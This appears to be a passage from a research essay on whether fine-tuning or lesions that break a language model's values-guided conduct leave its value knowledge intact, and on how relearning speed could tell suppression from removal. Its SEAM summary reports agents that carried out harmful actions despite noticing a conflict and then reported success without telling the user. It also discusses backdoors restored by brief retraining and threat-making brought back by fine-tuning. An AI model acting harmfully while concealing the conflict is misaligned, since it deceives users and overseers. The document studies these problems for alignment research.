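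Defining a language model's value knowledge as the ability to state, recognise and judge what people value avoids this dispute. A model may meet this definition by predicting what people would say, which philosophers call making moral judgements in an "inverted commas" sense. But a lesion that impairs conduct and spares this knowledge then shows only that a model can predict moral opinion without following it, which is less surprising than a person believing in honesty and lying.

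Roskies argues that the patients' brain damage cuts the path by which moral judgements normally engage emotion and motivation, while the moral concepts remain. If she is right, the knowledge and the systems that would act on it can both survive even a permanent loss of behaviour. A failure to recover, like quick recovery, therefore doesn't settle whether the disposition survived.

The patients' knowledge may not be wholly intact either. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that damage to this area also affects some moral judgements. We can therefore claim that a lesion spared value knowledge only for the kinds of judgement that were tested.

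People and language models also acquire this knowledge differently. Roskies cites evidence that early-life damage to the area prevents people from learning moral concepts, and concludes that they need the area to acquire these concepts but not to keep them. Language models can recognise harm before any safety training, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that this training does not systematically make harmfulness easier to read from their activations.

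### Does it matter whether the weights still hold the disposition?

One reply is that a reversible lesion is enough to support the claim. While the lesion lasts, the model still knows the values but does not act on them, so the two can be separate in a running model, whatever later training might do.

*SEAM* (2026) found the same gap in agents with no lesion. It gave the agents computer tasks in which a fact recorded about a person on one screen made an action on another screen harmful. Depending on the model, the agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. When asked separately about the same pages, they answered that the action should stop in 81% to 89% of the cases where they carried it out.

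The gap is real, but it is not always between knowing and acting. When the agents worked without step-by-step reasoning, they didn't mention the fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs, and the separate question may have prompted a connection they hadn't made while working. Their judgement in this mode was also weak. They answered "stop" to 62–73% of harmful tasks, but also to 38–44% of the harmless versions. Agents that did reason provide better examples of knowing without acting on it, since some noted the conflict, carried out the action anyway, and reported success without telling the user about the conflict.

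A single late step in a model's computation can separate knowing values from acting on them. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation they spend on each token. A probe at layer 16 scored harmful prompts above harmless ones 94.6% of the time. With the model and prompt held fixed, changing one later decision about a single layer could switch the response between refusal and compliance, even though the probe still strongly identified the prompt as harmful.

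*HARC* (2026) also finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly at right angles in certain layers of five families of models. That is weaker evidence of separation than a change in behaviour. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the directions for reporting and for reasoning were far from aligned in a second model, Falcon3 (an average cosine of 0.17), yet changing the reported colour still changed the outcome of the rule 49% of the time.

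The reply successfully defends the claim that a model can know values without acting on them, but not the claim that the behaviour would survive without the knowledge, because a conduct lesion doesn't test that.

Another reply is that a model's conduct is what affects people. A customer cheated by an assistant is no better off because it still has a dormant tendency to honesty. That seems right for a developer deciding whether to release the model today. But whether a tendency is dormant or removed matters if someone trains the model further. Ordinary fine-tuning may bring out a dormant harmful tendency, and a small repair may be enough to restore a dormant honest one.

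In comments on LessWrong, Sondej, the first author of RepSelect, says he thinks good behaviour wears away under unrelated training because the harmful tendencies were only disabled. He also reports that when he tried to remove a model's tendency to make threats, his method disturbed its ordinary text less than the baseline did, but fine-tuning could still bring the threats back.

### Rebuilding behaviour from knowledge

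Quick recovery might also mean that the lesion removed the disposition and the model then rebuilt it, with little training, from the knowledge that remained. This complicates the argument from small numbers of examples. The 140 pieces of secure code that realigned Wang and colleagues' model can't have taught it what a decent answer is, but they might well have taught it to give decent answers again.

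A rough calculation, which is not from the literature, shows why dispositions are different from isolated facts. Suppose that pretraining has taught a model 1,000 consistent ways of behaving, the honest shop assistant among them. Picking one of them takes

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits},$$

so five examples, each ruling out three-quarters of the remaining candidates, would suffice. The 157 four-choice questions in one of Deeb and Roger's test sets take 314 bits, and no answer helps with another. A handful of examples can't rebuild those answers, but it could rebuild a way of behaving that the model already knows how to describe.

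*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave a model reasoning performance that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its explanation is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability and the examples only taught a format for using it. It also cites LIMA, a 2023 project in which 1,000 examples were enough to align a model with users' preferences. LIMA began as a base model with no earlier assistant training to recover, so a model can acquire a disposition quickly without having had it before.

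The models, data and tests differ too much for the comparison of 1,000 with 140 to show that Wang and colleagues' model had a head start of about seven to one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned models with 12 kinds of training and then realigned each with 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most combinations, regardless of how the good data related to the bad. This result is equally hard to interpret because several explanations would produce it. A general disposition may have been hidden and then reappeared, or the model may take any decent example as a cue to rebuild decent conduct. The model may also have switched between characters, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links features of a helpful-assistant persona to aligned behaviour.

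If rebuilding is the right explanation, the lesion removed the disposition to act on the values rather than suppressing it, so that disposition is something more than knowing the values. But conduct that grows back quickly because the knowledge is still there probably depends on that knowledge, which counts against full separation.

### The comparison model that the argument needs

Telling survival from rebuilding takes a model that has the knowledge but never had the disposition. The idea extends an existing measure. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes relearn time, the number of passes through the data that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy, and the Anamnesis Index, which allows a margin of $\alpha$ per cent around that accuracy. The index divides the relearn time of the unlearned model by that of a model trained from scratch:

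$$\text{AIN} = \frac{r_\alpha(M_{\text{unlearned}})}{r_\alpha(M_{\text{scratch}})}.$$

A value near 1 suggests removal and a value near 0 suggests that something survived.

For dispositions, the denominator should be the time a model with matching value knowledge but no history of the disposition takes to learn it. A model trained from scratch without any relevant text would lack the knowledge as well as the disposition, so it would learn slowly. Compared with that model, one that had lost the disposition but kept the knowledge would relearn quickly, and the disposition would seem to have survived. This adaptation is a proposal, and no published study of values seems to have tried it.

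In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers from which standard defences had apparently removed a hidden bad behaviour. Brief retraining on a few examples restored the behaviour in these classifiers but not in one that had never had it. The comparison also exposed a fault in another of their tests, which at first produced the behaviour in that classifier too.

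*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for ten classes that classifiers had to forget. In models that had unlearned a class by fine-tuning, one recovery test raised average accuracy on that class from about 3% to 59%. The same test raised it from 0% to 70% in models retrained without the class, so recovery to 59% does not prove that fine-tuning had only suppressed the class.

### A worked example with invented numbers

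A hypothetical sales assistant is honest in 95% of test conversations where a lie would help. After fine-tuning on dishonest sales talk, it is honest in 10%, but its score on a test of recognising deception only falls from 92% to 91%.

The researcher builds a comparison model from the same base with the same training, but leaves out the conversations in which honesty loses a sale. This model also scores 91% on the knowledge test and goes through the same dishonest fine-tuning. Another model, trained on text without any discussion of honesty, has neither the knowledge nor the disposition. The researcher then trains each model on honest conversations about furniture until it is honest in 85% of test conversations about insurance. The table shows how many examples each model needs in two hypothetical outcomes.

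| Model | If the disposition survived | If the model rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated assistant | 40 | 380 |
| Same knowledge, never honest | 400 | 400 |
| Neither knowledge nor disposition | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Compared with the model that has the same knowledge, the ratio is 40/400 = 0.1 if the disposition survived and 380/400 = 0.95 if the assistant rebuilt it. Compared with the model that has neither, the ratios are about 0.007 and 0.063, both so small that a researcher with only that comparison would report suppression either way. The gap between 400 and 6,000 also measures how much knowing values helps a model acquire honest conduct.

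The researcher can't tell whether the difference between 380 and 400 examples is due to chance without repeating the training several times. If the comparison model needed anywhere from 250 to 600 examples in different runs, the ratio of 0.95 would be indistinguishable from 1.

The same method works for a knowledge lesion, with the roles changed. The researcher reteaches the knowledge and compares the speed with that of a model that never had it. These are the main possible outcomes:

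| Lesion | Result of relearning | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct lost, knowledge spared | Conduct returns much faster than in the model with matching knowledge | The disposition survived. Knowledge and conduct came apart in operation only |
| Conduct lost, knowledge spared | Conduct returns equally fast in both, and quickly | The lesion removed the disposition and the model rebuilt it. The disposition is distinct from the knowledge but probably draws on it |
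| Conduct lost, knowledge spared | Conduct returns equally fast in both, and as slowly as in a model without the knowledge | The lesion removed the disposition, and knowledge does little to produce it |
| Conduct lost, knowledge spared | Conduct returns more slowly than in the model with matching knowledge | The lesion left an opposing tendency or general damage |
| Knowledge lost, conduct spared | Knowledge returns much faster than in a model that never had it | The knowledge survived and may still drive the conduct. No dissociation |
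| Knowledge lost, conduct spared | Knowledge returns no faster than in a model that never had it, and other attempts to extract it fail | The conduct does not need the knowledge in the situations tested |

Only the last outcome would complete the double dissociation. It is also the hardest to prove, because equal relearning speed doesn't rule out knowledge that a probe or steering could still recover.

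### Making the comparison fair

The models have to match in more than knowledge. Rao and colleagues found that realignment looked much faster when the good answers were longer than the bad ones, so the relearning examples should be the same length as those that caused the lesion. Both models also need the same fine-tuning history. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 over five rounds. With one realignment dataset, the score for unsafe answers fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but in later rounds the model barely responded to either kind of training and the score settled at about 0.77. Even swapping the preferred and rejected answers within a single dataset didn't make the score retrace its earlier changes. Past training can therefore make a model slow to change for reasons unrelated to whether it once had the disposition.

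*UNO* gives an example of a ratio on the wrong side of 1, since its unlearned handwritten-digit models relearned less than the model retrained without the class. Applying the lesion to the comparison model too, as in the sales example, would show whether the lesion causes this resistance to relearning.

Models that lack a disposition to refuse are easier to find than models that lack a disposition to be decent in general. Base models can serve for refusal, but even the version of GPT-4o without safety training mostly gave decent answers. A model without knowledge of values is even harder to make, because moral judgements appear in nearly all human writing.

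An invented custom would avoid both problems, as invented authors do for facts. Researchers could write documents about a fictional town where it is rude to thank someone only once, and conversations in which a speaker follows the rule without mentioning it. They could then train one copy of a small model on the documents, another on the conversations, another on both and another on neither. This would give them every comparison model the argument needs, and they could make each lesion in the copy that had learned both. Testing the copy trained only on the conversations would also show whether a model can follow the custom without being able to state it.

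An experiment on an invented custom, such as a town's rule about thanks, would have the same weakness as Deeb and Roger's test with invented birthdays. Knowledge from fine-tuning can be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, and the town's rule is connected to far fewer stories, laws and arguments than honesty is. If a model kept following the custom after researchers had cleanly removed its knowledge of it, that would show that conduct can outlast knowledge in a language model, but it would leave open whether honest conduct can.
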